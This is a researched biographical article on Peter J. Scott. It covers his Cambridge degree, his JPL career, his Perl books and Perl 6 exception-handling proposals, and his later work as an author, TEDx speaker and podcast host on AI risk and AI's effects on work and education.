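# Peter J. Scott: from software engineer to AI author, podcast host and educator

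## Who is Peter J. Scott, and what was his career in software?

Peter J. Scott is a British-born software engineer who writes, speaks and teaches about artificial intelligence. He studied computer science at Cambridge and then worked for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA laboratory in California, run by Caltech, that builds and flies robotic spacecraft. He also wrote books and courses on Perl, a programming language widely used from the 1990s for system administration, text processing and early websites. His first book on AI, *Crisis of Control*, appeared in 2017.

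Justin Grammens's 2022 podcast interview *Peter Scott* opened with the question of how someone from JPL gets into artificial intelligence. Scott answered that he understood the technology from his work and had trained as a coach partly as a reaction to "being a computer programmer all day". He said the two interests came together once he had children. He felt he owed it to them to do what he could about the future of AI, and being self-employed left him free to do it.

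Scott's later work uses several terms that describe advanced AI and its dangers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of those tasks. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Scott's threshold for AGI is rather low. He told Grammens that a machine as smart as a five-year-old would be enough, because people know how to teach a five-year-old.

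### The Cambridge degree

Scott studied computer science at Cambridge from 1980 to 1983 and has a master's degree, according to *Peter Scott*, his profile in SpeakerHub's directory of public speakers. InformIT, the online shop for his publisher's books, lists the degree as a Master of Arts.

At Cambridge that title involves no further study. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge MA*, the university confers it by right on people who already hold its Bachelor of Arts, at the earliest six years after the end of their first term, and does not offer it as a postgraduate qualification. (An older version of the rule, in the statutes of the University of Cambridge, also required two years to pass after the BA. For someone who graduated in 1983 that would have made no difference.)

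None of these biographies lists a separate postgraduate course, which suggests that Scott probably took a bachelor's degree in 1983 after the usual three years and received the MA no earlier than the end of 1986. If so, the "master's degree" in his biographies is a genuine Cambridge title, but it represents undergraduate study, and readers who don't know the custom will assume he did postgraduate work.

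### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Scott moved to California to work for JPL and began in its navigation section, according to *Peter Scott*, a biography from Simon Fraser University in Canada, where he has taught. Spacecraft navigators use radio signals to work out where a craft is and how fast it is moving, then predict its path and calculate the engine firings that will correct it. He later moved to IT infrastructure. According to SpeakerHub, his work there included cybersecurity and enterprise architecture, the planning of how an organisation's computer systems fit together. None of the biographies names a mission he worked on or a program he wrote for one.

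The sources also disagree about how long he worked for JPL. Grammens introduced him in 2022 as having worked there for 16 years. SpeakerHub lists "over thirty years" as an employee and contractor. *Peter J. Scott*, a guest page for the American radio show Coast to Coast AM, has the same figure but describes the work in the past tense, as if it were over. But Scott told Grammens that he had "continued to work for them as a remote contractor since then", and Simon Fraser University, in or after 2023, still described him as contracting to JPL on enterprise architecture.

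Most of this is consistent if the 16 years cover only his time on the staff. Scott started his own business, Pacific Systems Design Technologies, in 1999, according to a MapQuest entry that summarises the company's website. That was 16 years after he finished at Cambridge in 1983. He would then have been an employee from 1983 to 1999 and a contractor afterwards, and "over thirty years" would be correct at any time after 2013. The author's note to his first book, by Scott and Wright (2001), is also consistent with this, since by then he was making his living from his own business.

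No source gives the year he started, so 1983 is inferred. That date would mean he arrived at JPL with a BA and got the MA later, whereas his biographies put the master's degree before JPL. On this reading, it is fair to say that he left the laboratory's staff. Calling him a former contractor in 2017, or at any other time before the 2022 interview, is harder to reconcile with his own words, unless he had a gap between contracts.

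All these accounts come from Scott, his publishers or his hosts, and none from JPL or NASA. The closest thing to outside support is InformIT's *Ed Wright*, which describes Scott's co-author on that first book as a software engineer at JPL and the leader of its Perl users group. This makes Scott's connection with the laboratory more credible, but it doesn't confirm his dates or duties there.

### Perl, and two proposals for its redesign

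Scott has developed software since 1981 and used Perl since 1992, according to InformIT. Addison-Wesley's press release for *Perl Medic* (2004) describes him as a Perl developer "for more than 20 years", which can't be right because Perl first came out in 1987. Perhaps someone confused his start in software with his start in Perl. His company, which MapQuest places in Port Angeles, Washington, sold Perl training, mentoring and code review, and he also did application development and systems analysis for large organisations.

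In July 2000, Perl's developers announced Perl 6, a thorough redesign of the language, and users submitted proposals called requests for comments (RFCs). Scott wrote two that August, both about how programs should handle errors.

In many languages, a program that tries to open a missing file or divide by zero *throws an exception*. It stops what it is doing, and control jumps outward to code written to *catch* that kind of error. Perl 5, the version then in use, had a crude form of this. A programmer wrapped the risky code in a block called `eval` and then searched the text of the error message to work out what had gone wrong. Scott complained that this meant playing "guessing games" and hoping that the wording would not change in the next release.

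As a remedy, Scott (2000) proposed in *Exception objects and classes for builtins*, known as RFC 80, that Perl's built-in functions report each error as an object of a standard class, such as arithmetic, memory or input/output. The object would carry the message, an identifying number, the severity of the error, and the file and line where it arose. A program could then check the kind of error without reading the message. Scott admitted that the idea was "very Javaish", after the language Java, and offered his list of classes only as a starting point for argument.

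The other proposal, RFC 63, was about how programmers should write the code that catches errors. In outline, Scott (2000), in *Exception handling syntax*, wanted something like this:

```
try                  { open the file and read it }
catch Exception::IO  { report the problem }
continue             { close the file }
```

When code in the `try` block throws an exception, Perl checks the `catch` blocks in order and runs the first one that matches. It then runs the `continue` block, whether or not a `catch` block matched. If the exception is still uncaught, or if one of these blocks has thrown a new one, Perl repeats the search in the next enclosing `try` block. If there isn't one, the program stops and prints the error message. Scott also wanted the blocks to share variables, so that the `continue` block could close a file that the `try` block had opened.

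People on the mailing list argued over the details. Some thought an uncaught exception should not travel outward automatically. Scott suggested letting programmers switch off chosen exceptions so that the program would continue at the next line, and he recorded "violent opposition" to that.

A rival proposal, RFC 88, went further than Scott's by keeping a stack of earlier exceptions behind the current one. Scott thought this excessive, because he had once tried it and never used anything below the top of the stack, but he wrote that he wouldn't mind if RFC 88 was chosen. By 23 August he had merged his RFC 63 into it, and he became a co-author of RFC 88 with its maintainer, Tony Olekshy.

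Larry Wall, who created Perl, gave his ruling in *Apocalypse 4* (2002). He accepted RFC 88, by then more than 2,400 lines long, with large changes. The main one bears directly on what Scott had asked for. Wall refused to let variables leak out of one block into the next, and moved the handlers inside the `try` block, where they can see its variables anyway:

```
try {
    open the file and read it
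    CATCH { report the problem }
    POST  { close the file }
}
```

So the program can still close its file, though with different syntax from Scott's. The idea in RFC 80 fared better in the long run. In Raku, as Perl 6 is now called, exceptions are objects, and all the built-in ones inherit from a single class named `Exception`. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Scott, because Java already worked in much the same way and Olekshy had made a similar proposal at about the same time.

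### Two books on other people's bugs

*Perl Debugged* came out in 2001, for readers who had used Perl for between a week and a year. Scott and Wright saw a drawback in Perl's main attraction, which is how easy it is to pick up. People who know little about programming can write something useful in it, but what they write tends to be fragile, and they lack the debugging skill that comes from years of mistakes. Scott and Wright wanted to show the irritating process of getting an example into shape, which most programming books leave out by printing only the polished examples.

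Much of the book's advice is about habits. Scott and Wright devote a chapter to "antibugging", their word for defensive programming, and advise readers there to describe a program in ordinary language before writing any code. They argue that someone who can't say it in natural language won't be able to say it in Perl. One of them recalls students whose code was "bleeding all over the screen" and who could not explain how it was supposed to work. In a comment that the publisher printed with its blurb, Rob Kolstad, coach of the USA Programming Team, called the book the first text he had heard of that tackled the teaching of debugging.

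In the first chapter, Scott and Wright also observe that maintenance may take more time than the original coding, particularly because the person doing it may not have written the program. Scott (2004) devoted his next book, the 336-page *Perl Medic: Transforming Legacy Code*, to this problem. Legacy code is old code that somebody has inherited and must keep running. The chapters follow a medical theme in which testing is diagnosis, rewriting is a transplant and upgrading is plastic surgery.

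In *Chapter 1. Introduction (First Response)*, Scott explains what to do before working on the program. He tells the reader not to panic and to decide whether to accept the job at all, since the start is the best time to refuse it honourably. He advises stalling if possible and using the time to find out what the work involves. The next step is to check which version of Perl the program's author wrote it for and what other code it depends on.

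Testing comes next, surprisingly early and before the reader changes anything, because a set of tests records what the program does now and will reveal a later change that breaks something. Scott concedes that adding tests to finished code is a chore, which he attributes to motivation. In the chapter published online as *Test Now, Test Forever (Diagnosis)* (2007), he jokes that robots able to write code won't have this problem, and that the rest of us can ponder the injustice while collecting unemployment pay.

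In *Chapter 4. Rewriting (Transplants)*, Scott advises rewriting a program from scratch if at all possible, even when it looks too long for that, because people remember what they have typed themselves and come to feel that the code is theirs. This advice is risky, since old programs are often full of small fixes that nobody wrote down, and it makes more sense after the tests than before them. Later chapters cover restructuring, upgrading and using ready-made modules from CPAN, the public library of Perl code. *Chapter 10. Increasing Maintainability (Prophylaxis)* covers how to avoid leaving the next person the same "albatross".

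Working programmers liked *Perl Medic*. Woehr (2004), in a *Dr. Dobb's* magazine review also titled *Perl Medic*, praised the order of the steps, with testing "right where it should be", and the plain practices for keeping code maintainable. A blog review, *book review perl medic by peter j scott* (2005), called it a best-practices book in disguise and its account of testing the best the reviewer had read. Macdonald, in *Perl Medic*, a review for Edinburgh's Perl user group, reports finishing the book in one sitting and singles out the chapter on upgrading, which lists clues to the version of Perl an old program was written for. Macdonald objected to the back cover's unsupported statistic and its claim that the book was "the first systematic guide to Perl software engineering". The book is now out of print.

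### Courses and talks

Scott also taught while he was writing. According to *Peter Scott*, a biography from the technology publisher O'Reilly, he taught Perl all around North America and often spoke at the company's open-source conference. According to InformIT, he also spoke at YAPC, a series of low-cost Perl conferences, and founded a local Perl user group. He spoke on the 2002 Perl Whirl, a conference held on a cruise ship. Wall posted *Apocalypse 4* from a Perl Whirl in the Caribbean that January, so he and Scott may well have been on board together when the ruling on RFC 88 came out.

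Scott next made a video course, *Perl Fundamentals* (2009), and wrote the Perl Certificate series for the O'Reilly School of Technology, which taught programming online. The website Learning Perl carried an introductory video for each. Scott presents *Perl Fundamentals* himself in one, and Trish Gray of the O'Reilly School introduces him in the other. He then made a second video course, *Beyond Perl Fundamentals*, and announced a preview of it on his Perl blog, *Peter Scott*, which has posts from September 2012 to August 2013.

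## How did he come to write and speak about the risks of AI?

While he was teaching Perl, Scott also trained as a coach. According to SpeakerHub, he has a certificate from the International Coaching Federation, a professional body, and another in neuro-linguistic programming (NLP) from John Grinder, who developed the method with Richard Bandler in the 1970s. NLP practitioners coach people by working on how they talk, think and picture things to themselves. Psychologists generally regard it as pseudoscience because controlled studies have not supported its main claims. It is unrelated to natural language processing, the branch of computing behind chatbots, which has the same initials.

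His biography on the same site describes him as "half business coach, half information technology specialist, half teacher, three-quarters daddy". In 2022, he told Grammens on Conversations on Applied AI how programming, coaching and fatherhood had led him to AI. He mentioned C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who complained in a 1959 lecture that scientists and literary people no longer understood each other. Scott applied the idea loosely, arguing that a good future with AI needs people who understand human beings as well as people who understand machines. He said he now kept meeting researchers who combined AI with neuroscience, philosophy or ethics, subjects that he said "did not intersect in my world" twenty years earlier.

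The podcast AI and the Future of Work gives a similar account in its notes for another interview, saying that raising children made Scott realise AI could do both good and harm, so he left NASA and changed careers. The break was less sharp than that, because he kept contracting for JPL. The change is also hard to date. His Perl blog ran until August 2013 and his first book on AI came out in February 2017, so his published work changed subject between those dates, though he may have been talking about AI earlier.

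### The Heinlein Centennial

Some years before the book, Scott helped create a convention for the hundredth birthday of the American science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, which fell on 7 July 2007. In *The Heinlein Centennial*, Keith Kato, who looked after the exhibits, credits the idea to Scott, Bill Patterson and James Gifford. Patterson had co-founded the Heinlein Society, and Gifford had written a reference book on Heinlein's work.

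The convention had an awkward start. Scott chaired the Heinlein Society's own plans for the centennial year for a couple of months, then resigned. Kato thought those plans were "stultifying," with regimented meals, only one event at a time, and a membership fee that might have been more than $1,000 per person. Scott's departure caused bad feeling, and an item in the society's newsletter discouraged members from going to the rival event.

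Kato estimates that about 800 people went to the three-day convention in Kansas City anyway, while Scott's biographies give the figure as "over 700". Scott was largely in charge of the programme, which had more than 100 panels, sometimes six at once. The chairman, Tim Kyger, worked on space policy for a member of Congress and used his contacts to bring in Michael Griffin, then head of NASA. Gifford lent the convention a fairly large sum at a critical moment. The Heinlein Society's *Kansas City 2007* lists Scott on the four-man steering committee and describes the whole event as the work of volunteers, with even the senior organisers paying their own way.

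This is one of the better supported claims in Scott's biography, because neither account comes from him and one comes from the society he had walked out on. But he makes rather a lot of it: on SpeakerHub, he lists the convention among the experiences that equip him to imagine "a delicate solution to the existential threats facing humanity". Running a programme of 100 panels is a real achievement, but it doesn't qualify him as an expert on AI risk.

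The organisers jokingly called themselves "Cell B", after the secret cells in Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. In the novel, a computer that becomes conscious helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. Ten years later Scott was hoping for an alliance between people and a benevolent machine, and the blurb for one of his talks included the question of what would happen when AI "wakes up". He may have had Heinlein in mind, but in his published explanations of his interest in AI he mentions only his work and his children.

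Kato says that Scott, Gifford and Kyger all dropped out of science fiction fandom after the convention. Scott and Gifford evidently stayed in touch, since Gifford's small publishing house, Nitrosyncretic Press, published Scott's *Crisis of Control: How Artificial SuperIntelligences May Destroy or Save the Human Race* (2017), a 258-page paperback. Scott's Perl books had come from Addison-Wesley, a major technical publisher, but Gifford had worked closely with Scott, so the publication of *Crisis of Control* is weak evidence of what specialists thought of its argument.

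### The argument of *Crisis of Control*

Scott starts from the idea that technology's exponential advance creates two dangers at once. According to the publisher's description of *Crisis of Control*, these are "easy access to weapons of mass destruction by terrorists" and AI that could take over the infrastructure people depend on.

He explained both dangers in *Can We Control Our Intelligent Machines?*, an August 2017 interview with VOA News, part of the American government's international broadcaster. The first is that AI will give ordinary people the means to make biological weapons, so that "someone in their garage could create a killer virus" and kill millions. The second is a disaster that spreads through the networks connecting the world's infrastructure. The book's title refers to the question of "whether we can control what we create".

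The second danger differs somewhat between these two versions. In the publisher's description the AI itself takes over, while in the interview a person sets off the disaster, deliberately or by accident. The difference matters because good security and sensible laws might stop a person from misusing an AI, but would not be enough against an AI that had its own aims and was cleverer than the people guarding it.

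Scott links the two dangers in the blurb for his talk on SpeakerHub. He says the advances that produce powerful AI will also put bioterrorism within the reach of ordinary people, and asks whether we can make AI "so ethical and compassionate that it can save us from ourselves". On this view, superintelligence is a threat, but if people build it well, it is also the best protection against the killer in the garage. Giving up on AI would therefore seem to be no solution, because it would remove that protection without removing the killer.

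That step depends on where the killer's new abilities come from. If biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier without AI, Scott has a case for continuing to develop AI. But he told VOA News that AI would give ordinary people access to these weapons, and in that case holding AI back would reduce both dangers.

Scott wanted to change people as well as machines. By 2017, people were already trying to write rules for AI. VOA News mentions the Asilomar Principles, 23 statements that a group of AI experts had agreed on that January. Scott thought that ethics for machines would not be enough and called for "a new renaissance of the study of the human heart". He wanted more attention and money for the professions that "repair wounds in the human heart", presumably so that fewer people would want to use such weapons. With enough support, he said, the next revolution would be in human consciousness.

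Scott's work on AI brings his two careers together. In the 2022 interview, Grammens quoted Scott's earlier remark that a partnership between "human development" and software development was the key to the future. Scott described a hopeful version of that future to VOA News, in which the caring professions work alongside an ethical AI. It helps to cure cancer and even ageing, and may have something to teach people about psychology and ethics. Humans share the planet with "a new species of silicon beings" far more intelligent than they are. Scott called this a utopia and said the alternative was the destruction of the human race.

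He expected enormous changes in work before either ending. According to his publicity for an appearance on the 'X' Zone, a Canadian radio show, reproduced in Spreaker's *XZRS*, nearly half of all job functions "will be" automated, "with virtually no alternatives". The note to that claim links to an Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Scott's claim goes further than his source, because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might become able to do and did not predict that employers would automate all of them.

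Scott told VOA News that AI would take over the jobs of chief executives and finance chiefs, and that therapists and psychologists would last longer because their work draws on human experience. Earlier revolutions in technology had also destroyed jobs, but this time he saw little higher-level work left for people to move into. He said that even programming and maintaining the machines was a matter of transferring knowledge, and that once machines learned to do it they would "transform the world in an instant". He thought it might take them 10 years or 50 to learn.

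The 'X' Zone publicity on Spreaker presents a more comfortable view of the near future. Scott held that the best chess players were now pairs of humans and computers, and he expected the same of office work such as internal auditing. Chess has turned out to be a poor example, because programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing to their play. If other work goes the same way, the partnership is only a stage before computers replace people.

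### Objections to the book

*Perl Medic* drew several reviews from working programmers, but *Crisis of Control* seems to have had no substantial independent review from the press or AI risk researchers. The closest thing to a published objection is one reader's comment under the VOA News interview.

It is quite a good comment. The reader doubted that AI could enable an average person to make biological weapons, because that person would still have to understand the AI's instructions, get the equipment and obtain usable biological material. Better instructions help with the first problem but much less with the other two. The reader also thought that a household robot's strength and reach would limit how dangerous it could be, and that engineers would still have to interpret an AI's output. Scott does not appear to have replied.

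Scott was raising his worry about biological weapons with radio audiences in 2017, and the leading AI developers now plan for that risk. In 2025 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with limited training to make such weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, and making these weapons still requires equipment and material.

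His remedy is harder to defend. If one person in a garage can kill millions, better therapy has to reach nearly everyone who might become that person, and it is hard to imagine any profession managing this. The ethical AI would have to catch whoever the therapists miss. To do that, it would need to watch people closely and have the power to stop them, which brings back the question of control that the book is about. The trustworthy AI would also have to arrive before the virus does.

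### Radio and lectures

At first, Scott promoted these ideas mostly on talk radio. He appeared twice on Coast to Coast AM, an overnight show best known for UFOs and the paranormal. He shared one programme with a guest discussing whether we live in a computer simulation, and the other with an author discussing consciousness after death. He also gave three interviews to Jim Blasingame, host of The Small Business Advocate, including one on how AI was changing employment and another on why the book was needed now and not ten years earlier or later. These shows gave him large or useful audiences, but their hosts were unlikely to test his argument as a specialist would.

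By 2020 he was speaking at universities. SpeakerHub lists talks on AI and employment at the University of Victoria on 16 January and at Royal Roads University the next day. It also lists one called "The Future of Inhuman Resources" at the Vancouver Convention Centre on 28 April. British Columbia had banned large gatherings by then because of the pandemic, so that talk probably didn't go ahead as planned.

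### The House of Lords, February 2020

Scott's biographies describe his best-known engagement differently. According to Simon Fraser University, he spoke in the House of Lords in February 2020 before an all-party parliamentary group on the future of AI. The University of Victoria says he testified "before a British parliamentary committee". Victoria Buzz's *12 TEDx Talks happening at Royal Roads this February* and a biography for the Future of Education Technology Conference say only that he spoke to the House of Lords.

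An all-party parliamentary group is different from a select committee and from the House of Lords itself. It is an informal club of members of both Houses who share an interest. It has no official status in Parliament, and an outside organisation often runs its office. APPG AI (2024) names the Big Innovation Centre as the AI group's secretariat. A select committee is a formal body that one of the Houses appoints. It can call for witnesses and papers, and the government is expected to answer its reports. Outsiders who speak at the House of Lords do so in one of its committee rooms, at the invitation of some of its members, and not in debate.

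The word "testified" is understandable, because the AI group calls its sessions "Evidence Meetings", which APPG AI (2026) describes as formal gatherings where experts and others provide evidence to inform parliamentarians. Someone who has spoken at one can fairly say that they gave evidence. But the word "committee" is wrong. The Lords' select committee on AI had finished its work in 2018. Peers returned to the subject in October 2020 through a different committee, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is an official transcript that lists every member and witness. Lord Clement-Jones, one of the peers at that hearing, was also co-chair of the all-party group by 2024, so the two bodies are easy to confuse.

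No speaker list from the group has turned up for February 2020 to settle whether Scott took part. *ARG-tech at the Lords* (2020), a post signed "chris" from a research group at the University of Dundee, offers some indirect support. It reports that Chris gave evidence to the all-party group on AI at the House of Lords on 10 February. It does not mention Scott, but the place and month match, so this was probably the same meeting. If so, the parliamentarians heard two rather different speakers, because Chris had come to tell them how far off AGI still was.

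The date also fits Scott's other engagements. He was due to speak in British Columbia on the evening of Friday 7 February, which left him the weekend to reach London. He very likely did address the group. Simon Fraser University's wording is the most accurate, and the other descriptions make the occasion sound grander than it was.

### The TEDx talks

That Friday engagement was a warm-up for a TEDx talk. TEDx events are local conferences that volunteers organise under licence from TED, the American organisation known for short recorded lectures. According to his biographies, Scott has given three TEDx talks.

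There is little record of the first talk. SpeakerHub lists a "TEDx Brighouse Video", with no date. The talk could have been in Brighouse, Yorkshire, or in the Brighouse district of Richmond, near Vancouver. The next entry on the page uses the subtitle of *Crisis of Control*, which suggests that Scott was presenting the book's argument.

The second was "How to save us from being left behind by AI", which Scott gave at TEDxBearCreekPark in the Bell Performing Arts Centre in Surrey, British Columbia, on 29 February 2020, according to the Surrey Board of Trade's *TEDx BearCreekPark2020*. Three weeks earlier he was on the bill with other speakers for an evening at a retirement home in the same city, which the local paper announced in *Series of TEDx talks offered at Peninsula Retirement Residence*. His biographies say he had an audience of a thousand at TEDxBearCreekPark, a fair rounding of the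 organiser's figure of "over 900" in the Surrey Now-Leader's *Compelling messages from 12 speakers named for TEDxSurrey on February date*. TED later put the talk on its own website. The title suggests that Scott's concern had moved from the survival of the species to people being left behind, which would fit the lectures on employment he had been giving that January.

Scott gave the third talk, "Will AI have to be able to feel?", at Royal Roads University on 25 February 2023. The audience was much smaller, with only 100 tickets available, according to Victoria Buzz. Scott asked whether people can trust something that has never suffered, according to YAM Magazine's *TEDxRoyalRoadsU's First Annual Event Inspires and Informs* (2023). He imagined that people would one day stop typing questions and converse in sound and pictures with a superhuman intelligence that had learnt to respond with compassion.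 The video came out in July 2023.

This takes up the "ethical and compassionate" AI of his earlier talk. A machine could learn to say kind and helpful things without feeling compassion, much as an actor can. If that is enough for trust, the answer to the question in Scott's title is no. But if trust requires a history of suffering, a trustworthy AI would have to be able to suffer, and deliberately making one raises a moral problem. Accounts differ on how far Scott went. Simon Fraser University described the talk as being about why AI "might need" empathy, while the Future of Education Technology Conference described it as being about why we need to develop AI that has it.

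Even the number of talks is slightly uncertain. In a holiday episode of his podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and You*, Scott discussed getting to the TEDx stage "three times". The episodes listed beside it go up to number 74. The show is weekly and began in June 2020, so the holiday episode probably dates from the end of 2021, more than a year before the talk that his biographies call his third. He may have been counting the evening at the retirement home. In the same episode, he also talked about evaluating technology speakers for a large TEDx event.

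## What does he do as a podcast host, and what does he say about AI?

Scott hosts *Artificial Intelligence and You*, a weekly podcast for a general audience. It began on 22 June 2020, four months after his TEDx talk in Surrey. In his notes for the first episode, Scott (2020) promised "some excitable explanation" of the show and guests ranging from neuroscientists to science fiction authors. He wrote that AI was "quietly reshaping the workplace" and creating the conditions for social and economic upheaval while people had other urgent problems.

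According to London Futurists, a British discussion group, Scott's podcast regularly covers three questions: what AI is, why it will affect you, and how you and your business can "survive and thrive" through the AI revolution. Most episodes are interviews, which Scott often splits over two weeks. He also discusses the latest AI headlines and posts the transcript and links on Human Cusp, his website and blog.

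By late September 2026 the show had 327 episodes and 396,300 downloads, according to its own page, AI and You (2026). There were 327 Mondays from the first episode to the one on 21 September 2026, so Scott seems not to have missed a week in more than six years. The audience is modest, at about 1,200 downloads per episode, and some of those won't have been played because many apps fetch new episodes automatically.

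That August he recorded an hour-long retrospective of every episode since number 100, with something interesting about each. It covers more than 200 episodes, so each gets about 15 seconds.

### Guests and subjects

Scott's first guest, on 29 June 2020, was Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. They discussed Taiwan's use of digital tools against the coronavirus and Tang's policy of fighting false rumours with humour. Guests that winter included Ted Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford.

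Another was Katie King, a British consultant who advises businesses on AI. In the notes collected at AI and You (2021), Scott disclosed that he was a partner in her consultancy. King also belonged to a task force of the all-party parliamentary group on AI, which Scott had very likely addressed at the House of Lords in February 2020. He may have come to speak there through her, though his notes don't mention a connection.

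By 2025 Scott was spending a lot of time on education. His guest for the last two weeks of January was Mutlu Cukurova of University College London, co-author of UNESCO's framework for what teachers should know about AI. Nick Potkalitsky, who leads work on AI in the curriculum at an American school, followed in February. According to AI and You (2025), Scott thought virtually every issue around AI showed up in education and that teachers were "on the front lines of this disruption".

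Scott spent five weeks in a row on the subject, from 13 October to 10 November. Becky Keene argued for optimism, Alyson King discussed cheating and the software that wrongly flags students for it, and Gerry White described what was happening in classrooms. In his notes on a later page of AI and You (2025), Scott explains that he kept returning to schools because "that's where we're training the generation that will save the world."

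The podcast continued to cover subjects besides education. The same year, Scott interviewed an anthropologist of religion, a memory researcher, and Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher at whose open-source conference Scott had often spoken in his Perl days. In November he discussed AI and democracy with the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Episodes in the summer of 2026 covered protein folding, consciousness and the control of AI. This range may reflect which guests were available as much as any plan of Scott's.

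Many of these guests hold strong views that Scott doesn't necessarily share. Craig Kaplan, an entrepreneur who appeared in December 2025, argues that superintelligence could be safer and more profitable as a "democratic" collective of many AIs. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who appeared on 31 August and 7 September 2026, argued that we are living in a particular kind of simulation, probably meaning the model of the world that each brain builds for itself. Scott's own opinions are easier to find in the episodes he presents alone and in interviews where he is the guest.

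### Early solo episodes and the 2022 book

Scott recorded three solo episodes in the show's first winter. One was a holiday episode about getting to the TEDx stage, released on 21 December 2020.

On 25 January 2021 he expanded on the ideas in his Surrey talk, arguing that AI was setting the pace of life and asking whether people were on an unsustainable path and how they might get off it. According to his profile on Qwoted, a site where journalists look for experts, people now check their messages every six minutes on average, and AI will make life faster still. The profile also quotes him as saying that "we're not in a duel with AI – it's a partnership", a much milder view than the warnings he gave on talk radio in 2017.

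A week later he gave an overview of the technology for people with no computing experience. It covered topics from "good old-fashioned AI", in which people write the rules a program follows, to capsule networks, a design the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hoped would recognise an object from any angle. Capsule networks have mattered much less than large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next.

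Scott's second book on AI came out in 2022 with the same title as the podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and You*. Like the podcast, it was about what AI means for the individual, whereas *Crisis of Control* had been about the fate of the human race. London Futurists held a webinar on the new book and described its aim as helping "people from all walks of life" to understand what AI means to them. The webinar's topics included autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles. Lopez Research's *Peter Scott On Challenges and Opportunities with AI* (2022), another podcast interview, introduced him as someone whose mission is to help people get along with AI.

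Sources differ on how many books he had written by then. London Futurists calls this one his second, which is right only if the Perl books don't count. The transcript of Grammens's interview has "book number 10", perhaps because the transcription software misheard "two". Scott told Grammens he had expected to write it in an hour a day, but it took a deadline and then "a whole lot of work". He said he needed time to forget the experience before he could consider writing another.

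### What he predicted in October 2022

That interview is also the fullest record of what Scott thought just before the chatbot boom. He and Grammens discussed the humanoid robot that Tesla had shown about a week earlier, so they must have recorded it in early October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

Scott gave Grammens a layperson's definition of AI: something that does what a human could do "but couldn't really write down the steps for". People recognise faces without knowing how, so no programmer could write out the method, yet a computer can learn it from examples. Scott liked this definition because it refutes the old idea that computers only do what people program them to do. He admitted that it covers only part of AI and leaves out, for instance, programs that do things no human can do.

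Scott would not give a date for AGI. He called it "an unknown distance off" and recalled that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had said it might take five years or 500. He had also noticed that AI without general intelligence kept doing things people had thought would require it. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As Scott told the story, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that chess required thinking, and now realised that it didn't.

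This view of progress makes AGI hard to recognise when it arrives, because each new success may only show that the task didn't need general intelligence. His other standard, a machine as smart as a five-year-old, is also inconclusive, since current models know far more than any child but learn very differently.

Scott thought the first sign of a road to AGI would be AI becoming less brittle. In 2022, adding a little noise to a picture of a poodle could make a program label it an ostrich with high confidence, and a program that had mastered a video game would fail if the paddle moved by a few pixels. By Scott's test, AI is probably now on that road, because the leading models handle text, pictures and computer code in one system and can do many unfamiliar tasks, although researchers can still fool them.

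He was pessimistic about self-driving cars. The industry had spent billions, yet "level five", a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, looked "further away than ever". He suspected that it might depend on general intelligence, and said that in that case it was probably more than five years away. This implies that AGI was too, so he was less agnostic about its date than he sounded. Driverless taxis have since made a lot of progress without AGI and now carry passengers in several cities, but they keep to set areas, which counts as level four. His forecast, which runs until October 2027, has held so far.

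Scott had also kept thinking that disappointment over self-driving cars would bring on an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest like those of the 1970s and 1980s. He said everyone he had asked disagreed, and he left it at "we'll see". They were right, as ChatGPT arrived within two months and investment in AI has grown enormously since. He returned to the subject in his year-end episode of 29 December 2025, when he and two other podcast hosts discussed whether an AI bubble might pop in 2026 (AI and You, 2025). No such bubble had popped by early December 2026.

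Scott has more or less acknowledged that two of his smaller predictions have aged badly. He told Grammens that writing prompts for AI image generators was a new kind of disruptive service, with no competition from other people or from AI. In August 2026 he said the career advice "Become a prompt engineer" was once cutting edge but "now is quaint and pointless".

The other concerned AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Scientists had worked out about 190,000 structures at great expense, and AlphaFold added some 200 million. Scott said in 2022 that increasing knowledge by a factor of 1,000 was bound to create entire new industries. But most of the new structures are predictions that nobody has checked in a laboratory, and knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. By August 2026 Scott hadn't yet seen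 the revolution he was expecting, and he asked Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, why not.

Some of his business advice is out of date too. He told companies that AI needed hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, preferably millions. He also said that a firm competing with Walmart should find data of its own or consider "an exit plan". A small firm can now rent a general model that is already largely trained and can learn a new task from a few examples.

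### A sense of agency

Scott's main message to worried companies in 2022 was that people need a sense of agency. He compared them to passengers in the back of a car and said that the technology companies don't know exactly where they are going either, but are less frightened because they are driving. He likes to distinguish disruption, "when the unknown visits you," from exploration, when you visit the unknown.

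He gave the example of insurance adjusters, who inspect damaged cars and settle claims. AI could already do this from a customer's photographs, so he advised insurers to move adjusters into work that uses their experience with people. This advice is sensible but limited, because the insurer decides whether the adjuster gets the new job, and a coach can make someone feel more in control without giving them more say in such decisions.

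Scott had also become less sure which jobs were safe. In 2017 he expected therapists to last longer than most, but now he mentioned AI products that people were already using as a therapist at three in the morning, when a human therapist might not answer the phone. He thought film composers were also at risk, because people watching a film don't ask who wrote the music, whereas a concert audience wants to know about the composer.

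He returned to the question of control in July 2025, in a joint episode with David Wood and Calum Chace, the hosts of the London Futurists podcast. Both had already been guests on his show, according to AI and You. They discussed AI safety, boycotts of AI, and AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions.

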